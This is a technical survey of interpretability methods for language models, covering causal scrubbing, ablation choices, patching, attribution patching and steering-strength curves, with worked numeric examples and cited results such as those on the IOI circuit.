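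In one of Redwood's examples, the input is three numbers. Nodes A, B and C each receive all three, and node D combines A, B and C. According to the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks the second number, and D is true if either check is true. C and the third number are irrelevant. The correct label is true if either of the first two numbers is greater than 3. With invented inputs, one run could go as follows:

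1. Draw a reference input, (5, 0, 7). Its label is true.
2. At D, any input on which "either number is greater than 3" is true will serve. Draw (2, 6, 1). On this input the first check is false and the second is true.
3. For A, draw an input on which the first check is also false, (1, 9, 4). The hypothesis implies that A uses only the first number, so keep the 1 and take the other two numbers from a random input. A runs on (1, 8, 6).
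4. For B, draw an input on which the second check is also true, (7, 5, 2). Keep the 5 and take the other two numbers from another random input. B runs on (0, 5, 9).
5. For C, take the activation from any random input, such as (3, 3, 8).
6. Compute D from these three activations, and compare the output with the label of the reference input.

If the hypothesis is right, D is still true. If A also depends on the second number, the 8 can change A's value. If D depends on C, the random activation from (3, 3, 8) can cause an error.

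The researcher repeats this for many reference inputs and calculates how much of the network's performance remains. In Redwood's parenthesis study, 100 per cent is the performance of the unaltered network and 0 per cent is its performance when the labels are shuffled. If no two inputs are interchangeable under a hypothesis, nothing can be replaced, so the hypothesis scores 100 per cent even though it explains nothing.

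Redwood Research chose resampling over zero and mean ablation because it wanted to test the claim that an activation carries no information relevant to the task. This differs from the claim that the network would work equally well if the activation were missing or constant, and the example of h² shows that one can be true when the other is false.

### What the scores showed

Redwood's first case study tested claims about a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The first claim was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and one checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Two more claims specified how the heads get this information. The network kept 88 per cent of its performance when Redwood tested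 the first and second claims together, 84 per cent with the first and third, and 72 per cent with all three.

More specific claims permit more replacements, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse explanation. A single run of the most specific test combined up to 51 inputs. The percentages also look better than the underlying losses. With all three claims, the loss was 1.22, while a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26 per cent probability of balance, the overall frequency of balanced sequences, would have had a loss of 0.57.

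The second case study examined induction heads, which predict B after "A B … A". The usual account is that such a head attends to the token after the earlier A and copies it. In a two-layer model, a hypothesis based on this account kept only 35 per cent of performance. Redwood then revised the hypothesis to let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, let information flow through more paths and treat three first-layer heads as special cases. This raised the figure to 86 per cent. The result is good evidence that the simple account was incomplete for this model, but weaker evidence for the revised account, because Redwood revised it in response to the scores.

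A few months later, one of the researchers wrote in a comment about the percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean."

### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on artificial graphs for which the right hypothesis is known. One graph adds four digits in a certain order, and 24 hypotheses cover every possible order. The correct order had an error of 0, and the error grew as more of the order was wrong. For comparison, shuffling the labels gave an error of 68.2. The method therefore works well when the original graph makes no mistakes.

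When the graph does make mistakes, errors can cancel. Another graph adds several numbers, the last of which is +1 or −1, and then wrongly adds 2. Its answers are always off by 2. A false hypothesis states that the last number is irrelevant, so causal scrubbing replaces it at random:

- In half of the runs, the new number equals the old one and the error is still 2.
- In a quarter, −1 replaces +1. The total falls by 2, which corrects the mistake, and the error is 0.
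- In a quarter, +1 replaces −1. The total rises by 2, and the error is 4.

The average error is (2 + 2 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2, as before, so the false hypothesis keeps 100 per cent of performance. Checking each input separately would reveal the problem, because half of the answers have changed.

Redwood Research describes a related failure, in which a hypothesis that omits a link between two terms can score higher than one that includes it. If two terms in a sum always equal the same random number, with variance 1, their sum has variance 4. When the hypothesis omits this link, the algorithm draws the terms independently and the variance falls to 2. This can raise the score if the variance is noise that harms the network.

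A hypothesis can also pass because it is too coarse. If one node in the simple graph stands for "sorts the list", it covers every sorting algorithm that the corresponding part of the network might use, so passing the test doesn't show which one the network uses. The method also cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data, because both give the same groups of interchangeable inputs. If no other input has the required property, the method has nothing to swap in, as with h₁ and the restricted draw.

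Causal scrubbing also doesn't test the values of the high-level variables directly. It uses the hypothesis only to group inputs. A rival hypothesis that D is true when *neither* number is greater than 3 gives the same two groups with their names swapped, so it gets the same score. All the replacements should preserve the output, so causal scrubbing, unlike an interchange intervention, never checks that changing the variable changes the output as predicted.

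A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. If swaps that should be harmless under the hypothesis do harm, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. A high score shows only that one prediction was correct, which can also happen when the hypothesis is false.

### The IOI circuit under other ablations

A circuit is a set of components and connections that is supposed to account for a behaviour. Researchers usually test its faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this formula with mean ablation:

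faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full network − everything ablated).

The ablation determines both the circuit's result and the zero point of the faithfulness scale. Suppose the full network has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit has 3. If the fully ablated network has 0, faithfulness is 3/4. If another replacement gives the fully ablated network 2 and leaves the circuit at 3, faithfulness is (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 1/2.

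The researchers who described the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small reported that it recovered 87 per cent of the full logit difference. They measured this without subtracting a fully ablated baseline. Outside the circuit, they replaced activations with averages over prompts that contain three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other choices:

- Resampling from the same kind of prompts gave lower scores than averaging over them. The difference was clear when they ablated whole components (p = 0.00001) but not statistically significant when they ablated single connections.
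- Ablating connections instead of components gave much higher scores. At the token positions named in the circuit, the median was well above 100 per cent.
- The score rose steadily with the number of prompts behind the average. The original study had used about seven per sentence template.

Scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. These results weaken the claim that the circuit reproduces 87 per cent of the behaviour, because that figure comes from one combination of choices, but they do not show that the wrong heads are in the circuit. Miller and colleagues report similar results for two other published circuits, one for completing Python documentation and one for recalling which sport an athlete plays.

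Li and Janson asked how close the published circuit is to the best possible one of its size. With the best constants as replacements, their search found circuits with 29 per cent less loss. With mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, it found circuits that were smaller and had 84 to 85 per cent less loss. The pattern was similar for a circuit that handles prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", with 42 per cent less loss using the best constants and 70 to 84 per cent less using the other replacements.

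Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, because researchers built both circuits by hand from a detailed study of the model. But they are assuming that the circuits are right, which a faithfulness test is meant to check. Fitted constants could also make up for components missing from a circuit. The cautious conclusion is that both circuits look nearly optimal under one ablation and far from optimal under three others.

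### Noise and the location of facts

Corrupting prompts with Gaussian noise instead of a name swap changes which IOI heads a search finds. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the repeated name in 500 prompts, either by swapping it for the other name or by adding noise to its embedding, and then restored one attention head at a time. They measured the effect by the probability of the right answer. With the swap, they found one of the three heads that copy the answer and three of the four that steer those heads away from the repeated name. With noise, they found none of the copying heads and two of the four steering heads.

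Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer gave 58 per cent of their attention to the right name. After a swap, they showed the same pattern with the two names exchanged, but after noise they split their attention almost equally between the names (26 and 21 per cent). Restoring the heads that direct their attention gave a recovery score of 1.04 after a swap and only 0.49 after noise. Every head they counted as detected belonged to the published circuit, so the results did not contradict its published membership, although neither method would have found the whole circuit.

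The well-known claim that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts mainly in its middle MLP layers, while processing the end of the subject, rests on experiments that used the same kind of noise. The clear peak supporting the claim almost disappeared when Zhang and Nanda used the landmark swaps described earlier. This weakens the claim, but noise does not always exaggerate peaks, since swaps gave the sharper peak for some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

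Li and Janson repeated the experiment with a fitted constant in place of the subject's embeddings. The right answer had a probability of 30.6 per cent without corruption, 12.3 per cent with noise and 8.7 per cent with the constant. They then restored five attention layers at a time at the last token. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, whereas the highest recovery with noise was 20.2 per cent. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7 per cent with the constant and 7.0 per cent with noise. Noise had spread small effects over many layers and made the largest effect look smaller. These results support a role for late attention layers, but they do not re-establish the peak in the MLPs because they cover only attention.

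### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The claim that the IOI circuit includes backups for the heads that normally copy the answer has held up well. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads by ablating them in combination, and measures how reliably backup heads rank above others. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With zero, mean, resampled and Gaussian replacements, the scores ranged from 0.941 to 0.974. Ablating one head at a time gave 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means, so the choice of replacement mattered much more for this weaker method. The test covers only the backup heads.

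*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports a newer finding that also held with different replacement values. It studies models that learn from examples in the prompt to give answers one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Disabling certain attention heads reduced the rate of off-by-one answers to 0 per cent and raised the rate of ordinary answers to 100 per cent, whether the replacements were zeros, averages from ordinary addition or values specific to each prompt. The averages might themselves have caused the models to add normally, but zeros could hardly do so. Because the rates reached their limits every time, they could not show whether the effect was stronger with some replacements than with others.

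Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed comparison in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The models they study have to continue a repeated sequence, so that "A B C D … A B C" leads to D. They ran an automated circuit search on five Pythia models, separately for common and rarer tokens, and found 75 circuits. The circuits' connections differed, which could suggest that the models use different mechanisms for different tokens. To test this, they started with the connections shared by all the circuits and added those specific to one group of tokens.

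| Model | Resample: same group / other groups | Mean: same / other | Zero: same / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.122 / 0.099 | 0.115 / 0.099 | −0.115 / −0.127 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.304 / 0.282 | 0.401 / 0.386 | 0.127 / 0.127 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 / 0.434 | 0.361 / 0.293 | 0.001 / 0.002 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 / 0.485 | 0.427 / 0.358 | 0.001 / 0.001 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 / 0.733 | 0.141 / 0.093 | 0.004 / 0.003 |

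The table gives the gain in accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the tokens that the connections came from and for other tokens. The gain for other tokens was 81 to 97 per cent as large as the gain for the connections' own tokens under resampling, and 66 to 96 per cent as large under mean ablation. The main conclusion, that most of the benefit is shared, therefore held under both replacements.

The small advantage for a circuit's own tokens is less certain. It was statistically significant in every model under resampling and in none under mean ablation, and it vanished under zero ablation. Makou and colleagues conclude that it comes from the resampled activations rather than from real specialisation, but their numbers do not establish this. In the three largest models, the advantage was two to four times as large under mean ablation as under resampling, so the lack of significance may only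 mean that the mean-ablation estimates were noisier.

Zero ablation left the same three models with almost no accuracy, so an advantage could not have appeared. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns against drawing conclusions from results at such a floor, where accuracy cannot fall any further. Of the zero-ablation results, only the one for Pythia-160M is clear evidence against an advantage.

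*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports another disagreement. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers kept a comparison group of heads and set all others to zero. The model did well, which would normally suggest that the group matters. But zeroing that group hurt performance much less than zeroing the proposed circuit. Zeroing the other heads may have removed interference, so a high faithfulness score under zero ablation need not mean that the retained heads perform the task.

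*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) validates its circuits with mean ablation. The paper reports that, in early results, even one of the two conditions of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy. It argues that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so mean ablation should make a circuit look worse than it is. This argument is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance, but weaker when a search selects circuits for their score under mean ablation, because the search can favour the rare cases in which an unnatural activation helps. The circuits have passed validation by mean ablation, but it is not yet known whether they would pass full causal scrubbing.

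We know of no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation on any of these three claims: the complete IOI circuit, the circuit that completes years, and the location of factual recall. The best evidence for them is still the comparisons by Zhang and Nanda, Miller and colleagues, and Li and Janson.

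## Do conclusions hold when the state is changed only in part?

Zero, mean and resample ablation all discard the activation that the network has computed. A researcher can instead keep some of it and vary the size of the change. If h is the activation on the base input and h_source its value on the source input, the main options are:

- Interpolation sets the site to h + α(h_source − h). Nothing changes at α = 0, and α = 1 is an ordinary patch.
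- A shift adds a multiple of a fixed direction, giving h + αv. This is steering.
- Scaling sets the site to αh.
- Affine replacement exchanges a unit's function for a straight line, az + b, where z is the unit's input. It can also serve to compress a network.

Affine replacement substitutes a straight line for a unit's function to test whether a behaviour needs the function's bend. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, z) and z is −1, 0 or 1. Its outputs are 0, 0 and 1, which no straight line can reproduce, so a behaviour that persists after the replacement doesn't need those exact outputs. If z were only −1 or 1, the line 0.5z + 0.5 would match the unit, and the replacement could not change the behaviour.

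Interpolation at α = 1, scaling at α = 0 and affine replacement with a = 0 are hard interventions. At other settings these edits are soft.

A plot of the output against α is called a dose-response curve, a term from pharmacology. Full patching gives only the two ends of the curve. Between them, the output may change steadily, stay constant until α = 0.9, or move away and come back, and each shape supports a different claim about the site.

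### Two examples that pull in opposite directions

Suppose h is 1 on the base input. Network A outputs 1 if h is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Network B outputs h + 2·max(0, 0.5 − h), where the second term is a backup that switches on when h falls below 0.5.

| h | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

In network A, lowering h to 0.8 does not change the output, although the output depends entirely on h. A null result from a mild change is therefore only weak evidence against such a dependence. In network B, setting h to 0 changes nothing because the backup takes over, but lowering h to 0.6 reduces the output to 0.6, revealing a dependence that the full ablation hides.

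If a researcher draws the strength at random and reports only the average output, readers cannot tell how the output varies with strength. When h is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the mean output is 0.5 in A and 0.75 in B, but many other curves have the same means.

### Self-repair and missed causes

Network B is a simple case of self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for a damaged one. Mueller classifies the backup heads in GPT-2 Small as preemption, where one cause stops another from acting. In the standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, so the breakage does not depend on her throw even though her throw caused it.

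Mueller writes that ablating single components would still find the active cause and miss only the backup. This is true if the backup compensates only partly. In network B the backup compensates exactly, so the ablation misses the active cause as well.

A mild change helps only if the backup does not fully compensate for it. If the backup supplied 1 − h at every value of h, the output would always be h + (1 − h) = 1, and changing h alone would never affect it.

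Mild changes also fail to reveal causes under overdetermination, where several causes act at once and each is sufficient. If the output is the smaller of 1 and a₁ + a₂, and a₁ and a₂ are both 1, lowering a₁ to 0.8 or even to 0 leaves the output at 1. Raising a₁ does reveal its effect on an input where both are 0, because setting a₁ to 1 raises the output to 1. Mueller recommends both experiments, and would count a component as a cause if ablating it weakens the behaviour or injecting activity into it produces the behaviour. He adds that in 2024 there was no confirmed case of such simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, where the effects of several components more often add up.

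Another remedy is to measure something closer to the edit than the final answer is. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M included a feature for the next item in a sequence, but nothing that caused it to activate. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the outcome. He found a chain from detectors of particular numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences.

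Ordinary patching also can't distinguish a component that passes on a signal from one that boosts or cancels it. To separate these cases, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, which lets the edit to one component reach only one chosen later component. If an edit that bypasses the later component still changes the output, the earlier component affects the output by at least one other route.

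### Attribution patching: the limit of small changes

Patching every component separately takes one run per component. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda estimates all the effects from the slope of each dose-response curve at its start. Each curve is g(α) = f(x, h + α(h_source − h)), where f(x, h) is again the output on input x with the site set to h.

1. The slope at α = 0 is g′(0) = (h_source − h) · ∇f, where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation in the unaltered base run.
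2. If the curve were a straight line, the full patch would change the output by exactly this amount.
3. The estimate is therefore g(1) − g(0) ≈ (h_source − h) · ∇f.

For example, if the two inputs' activations differ by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.2), the estimate is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. Estimates for every site require only one run on each input and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster than ordinary patching for every attention head and position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

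The estimate fails where the curve bends. In network A, the slope at h = 1 is zero, so the estimated effect of setting h to 0 is zero, but the true effect is −1. In network B, the slope at h = 1 is 1, so the estimated effect is −1, but the true effect is zero. The slope in B does correctly predict the fall of 0.4 when h drops to 0.6, so the estimate there works well for small changes and fails only when used in place of a full ablation.

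Nanda reports that the approximation is decent for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for the residual stream. He recommends using it to find candidates and then confirming them by actual patching. This would remove false alarms but would still miss a component like the one in network A, which would never become a candidate.

The method also treats effects as additive. It estimates the effect of all the heads in a layer by summing the estimates for each head, so it cannot detect cases where one head matters only if another is active.

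### Interaction effects grow with distance

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that ordinary patching measures this dependence and the component's own contribution together. The invented figures from the agreement example illustrate their decomposition.

- Denoising gives an effect of 4, the indirect effect calculated earlier.
- Noising lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0.5, an effect of 2.5.
- The difference, 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, is the interaction between the site and everything that bypasses it.

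The noising effect is therefore the denoising effect plus the interaction. This is also why the direct and indirect effects summed to 6.5 earlier, when the total effect was 5.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a bound on the size of the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × C.

Here δ_M is the difference between the component's outputs on the two inputs, δ_B is the corresponding difference in what bypasses it, and C is the greatest curvature of the later computation over the states involved. The interaction is zero if the effects of the component and the bypass add. In six heads of the IOI circuit, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to α as each head's output was interpolated towards its value on the other prompt.

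Weaker patches do not solve the problem, because they shrink the total effect along with the interaction. Suppose the output is m × b, and both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Setting m to 0 in the clean run lowers the output by 1, and setting it to 0.5 lowers it by 0.5. Denoising m alone has no effect at either strength, because b is 0 in the corrupted run, so both reductions are entirely interaction. Choosing more similar prompts is more effective, because it reduces δ_B as well as δ_M.

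The measured rankings fit this account. In GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation between the heads' noising and denoising effects was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it contained three unrelated names. With the unrelated names, the correlation in GPT-2 Medium was only 0.15.

Some heads in the IOI circuit appear important in only one direction:

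| Head (layer.head) | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Copies the answer | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 8.6 | Steers attention from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 10.7 | Favours the wrong name | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.9 can do much of the task when only its output is clean, but the network performs almost as well without it, so denoising ranks it first of 144 heads and noising ranks it 12th. Head 5.5 is useless by itself and matters only when later heads can use its signal, so it ranks 19th under denoising and 2nd under noising.

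A negative interaction suggests redundancy but does not show which parts are redundant. Four backup heads that resemble the answer-copying heads all have negative interactions, but ablating the copying heads hardly changes the effect of three of them. Head 10.2 has an interaction of only −0.07, but its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the copying heads are ablated.

Joint ablation shows such compensation more directly. In the circuit that picks a later year, ablating one early MLP lowers the score by 0.374, and ablating the next lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so each MLP partly compensates when the other is ablated.

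Benchmarks with known circuits may not expose methods to this problem. In 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no interaction for any component or input pair.

### Flat regions and sudden changes

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, interpolated the last token's activation after the first layer between pairs of prompts and recorded how far the final activation moved at 50 values of the interpolation weight α. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" as its last word, the output barely changed except for a jump partway through. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed almost linearly. For 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was typically sharper in larger models and later in training, while models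 with random weights gave nearly straight lines.

In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the plateaus to the MLPs of GPT-2 Large. The plateaus disappeared when they held the MLP outputs constant during the interpolation, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. More layers between the edit and the measurement made the plateaus flatter and the jump sharper. Some pairs of prompts showed no plateau.

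On such a curve, a small edit near the base input behaves like the change from 1 to 0.8 in network A. It may have almost no effect even if the activation is essential, and attribution patching would underestimate the effect of the full patch. A sharp jump is also weak evidence that the site holds a yes-or-no variable, because the layers after the site can produce the jump.

The model's response depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated early activations towards chosen directions while keeping the activations' length fixed. They recorded the angle at which the effect on a late layer crossed a threshold. Some directions came from contrasts between sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and others mixed two contrasts in equal or unequal proportions.

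The exponent p summarises the results and equals 2 if mixtures have no disadvantage against pure directions. It was about 2.3 for contrasts across six models, close to 2 for random directions, and 2.4 for wealth and gender. At p = 2.4, if the network is equally sensitive to two directions, an equal mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/2.4) ≈ 1.06 times as large as either direction alone, measured by the sine of the angle. The wealth and gender directions therefore have only a slight advantage over their mixtures.

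Plateaus also seem to be specific to natural activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found none around activations built from sparse autoencoder features. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) drew synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones. The Fréchet distance between the two sets would be close to zero, yet the models processed them differently. Natural activations usually grew in length from layer to layer, while synthetic ones shrank at many layers. At the layer where this difference best separated the two kinds, the AUROC was 0.965 to 0.997 in three models.

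As the synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth approached the natural rate. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues interpret this as error correction that pulls activations back towards natural regions. If they are right, later layers can partly undo an edit, which is another reason a mild change may not affect the output.

### Steering strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives dose-response curves for a simplified model whose logits are a linear function of the activation. Each token's logit then changes at a constant rate as α rises, but its probability also depends on the other tokens' logits. Suppose a researcher steers towards joy, and the logits of "the", "glad" and "happy" are 4, 2 + 2α and 3α.

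| α | "the" | "glad" | "happy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 11.9% | 88.1% |

The probability of "glad" is almost the same at α = 4 as at α = 0, so a test at only these strengths would miss the peak between them. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of most tokens in their model rises to a peak and then falls as α increases, while the probability of the target concept as a whole keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. Near zero, the loss on ordinary text grows with α², so doubling α roughly doubles the gain in the concept's probability but quadruples the increase in loss. They observed these patterns in eleven language models, with exceptions where strong steering produced mainly punctuation.

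At very high steering strengths, the prompt stops affecting the output. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each block, so later layers respond mainly to its direction, and as α grows, the direction of h + αv gets closer to that of v. If h and v are perpendicular and equally long, the angle between h + αv and v is 45° at α = 1 and 5.7° at α = 10. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if the researcher steers at every position, the output in the limit is the same for every prompt. Steering remains a soft intervention on the site at any strength, but its effect on the output approaches that of a hard one.

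Whole responses deteriorate sooner. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the expression of most personality traits rose at low strengths, peaked and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. This differs from the S-shaped curve because the raters judged finished answers, and an incoherent answer expresses little of any trait. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 responses from Qwen3.5-27B were coherent at strength 1, but only 63 of 313 were coherent at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5. Only one response at strength 1 met the criterion for misalignment. This low rate means that the edit was too weak, but a low rate at strength 5 could mean that the model could no longer write a meaningful answer.

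The coefficient α is a poor measure of how strongly an intervention changes the state. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that in a 2-billion-parameter model, the same coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24 as at layer 22, because activations at layer 24 had a larger norm (about 188 against 75). At layer 24 the text became incoherent and measured steerability collapsed. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compares methods by the norm of the edit divided by the norm of the original activation, which at least puts them on one scale.

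Comparing effects at a single strength can also mislead because their ratio may depend on the strength chosen. Suppose steering succeeds at a rate of α/(α + 1) in chat and α/(α + 2) when the model works as an agent. The agent always needs twice the strength for the same success rate, but its rate is 67 per cent of the chat rate at α = 1 and 90 per cent at α = 8. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) rejects a linear response in its own data and therefore measures how far one curve is shifted from the other along the strength axis. This separates potency, the strength needed for a given effect, from efficacy, the largest effect steering can reach.

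### When is successful steering evidence about a mechanism?

Two networks can have the same steering curve but different mechanisms. In the first, the output is 2h, and h varies between 0 and 1 with the prompt. In the second, the output is 2h + 2k, where k varies with the prompt and h is always 0. Adding α to h raises the output by 2α in both. Swapping h between prompts changes the output only in the first.

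The dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues describe resemble h in the second network. Mueller's rule would count h as a cause in both networks, since injecting activity has an effect in both. The rule identifies causes that ablation misses, but the researcher also has to check that the component varies in ordinary runs.

Bhalla and colleagues compared several methods of making language models mention topics such as coffee or yoga. One used sparse autoencoders, and another used the logit lens, which converts an activation into token scores with the network's final matrix. Both could succeed even though their edits pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. An edit made with the logit lens may work simply by raising the score of "coffee", because the residual stream carries the added vector straight to the output. If so, its success would reveal little about why the network mentions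 coffee in ordinary text. Asking for the topic in the prompt controlled the output better than any of these methods and kept the text more coherent.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also found that steering along wealth and gender directions together produced text with both themes, but they caution that interpretable steering alone does not show that a direction is a feature of the model.

Steering is better evidence when the change to the activation and its effect are both similar in size to those in ordinary runs. In the agreement example, adding v, the plural vector minus the singular one, to the singular prompt's activation recovers 80 per cent of the difference between the prompts. If the verb changed only at 10v, the researcher would have shown that the direction can control the verb, but not that it does so in ordinary runs. Adding 10v could also work through a hidden pathway.

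Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues compare steered activations with natural ones in this way. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations from English, Chinese and Greek text occupied separate regions, which they call basins, along the directions between the languages. As they moved English activations towards Chinese, the next token generally changed script at the boundary between basins. They then chose a separate strength for each token to place its activation at the centre of the neighbouring basin. The table gives the shares of most likely next tokens that were Chinese and that were clearly not Chinese.

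| Strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Other web text: Chinese | Other web text: not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Chosen from the basins | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

They conclude that basins play an active role in the model's computation. The evidence is moderate. Choosing the strength from the basins significantly reduced non-Chinese tokens, but it closed only about 9 per cent of the gap between the tuned strength and the best possible one on Wikipedia, and about 37 per cent on other web text. The comparison also didn't include another rule that adapts the strength to each token without using basins, so part of the gain might come from adaptation alone. The match between the basins and the positions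 of unaltered text is stronger evidence, because it does not depend on steering.

They also steered Llama 3 8B Instruct at only the first token of its reply to "Why is the sky blue?", moving the activation into the basin where ordinary refusals lie. The model refused to answer, and the unedited activations at later tokens also tended to fall in that basin. This supports the claim that the model uses this basin when it refuses. It does not show how the model decides to refuse a harmful request, because the edit replaced that decision and the later tokens continued a reply that had already begun as a refusal.

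## What must a reported effect state?

The effect of steering depends on the strength and prompts a researcher chooses. Patching results depend on similar choices, although papers often report them as a single score. Asiaee treats such a score as an average over a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions. Changing either distribution can change the score, so a claim such as "the simple model matches the network 95 per cent of the time" is incomplete unless it specifies both. Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, defines this average, then calculates how far an estimate from a limited number of runs might be from it.

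### The average behind a score

Let D be the distribution of inputs and Π the distribution of interventions. Let Y(x, i) be a score between 0 and 1 for running the network on input x under intervention i. The estimand is

θ = Σₓ Σᵢ D(x) Π(i) Y(x, i).

Two common measures fit this formula:

| | Interchange intervention accuracy | Patching recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from D | A base input | A clean prompt and its corrupted counterpart |
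| Drawn from Π | A source input and the variables to swap | The components to restore |
| Score Y | 1 if the network and the simple model agree, otherwise 0 | The recovery score, limited to the range from 0 to 1 |

The source input belongs to Π when the reported effect is interchange accuracy, but the corrupted prompt belongs to D when it is recovery. A paper that reports recovery and describes only its interventions could therefore leave out how it corrupted the prompts.

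*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fixes the counterfactual inputs for every prompt because these inputs largely define the task. For example, corrupting a prompt with a random name tests whether the model ranks the right name above a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name. These interventions are soft under the earlier classification because each prompt determines its own source. Fixed pairs make scores comparable between methods, but the scores apply only to those pairs.

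Limiting the recovery score also changes the estimand. Suppose recovery is 1.4 on half of the prompts and 0.6 on the other half. The average is 1, but it falls to 0.8 if 1.4 counts as 1. Without a limit, a few prompts can dominate the average. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) measured how far a circuit's ratio score was from the ideal value of 1. On one agreement prompt in GPT-2 Small, the error was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 edges (connections between components) but about 80 for a larger one. Errors this large usually occurred where the clean and corrupted outputs were almost the same, which made the score's denominator close to zero. Reporting the change in output alongside the ratio would make these cases visible.

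### Mild and severe swaps

Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network has two hidden layers of 512 units, and the simplified versions keep fewer units in the second. Variance-based pruning removes the units whose activations vary least, while affine replacement merges units using learned affine maps.

For each test, Asiaee drew two images and swapped each retained unit's value with probability p. The score is the share of tests in which the original and simplified networks chose the same digit.

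| Method | 128 units, p = 0.1 | 128 units, p = 0.5 | 256 units, p = 0.1 | 256 units, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-based pruning | 0.917 | 0.493 | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Affine replacement | 0.956 | 0.483 | 0.984 | 0.559 |

Both methods look almost perfect when about 26 of the 256 units change, but much worse when about 128 do. The pruned version probably looks worse at about 128 partly because the original network still receives information about the base image from the units that pruning removed.

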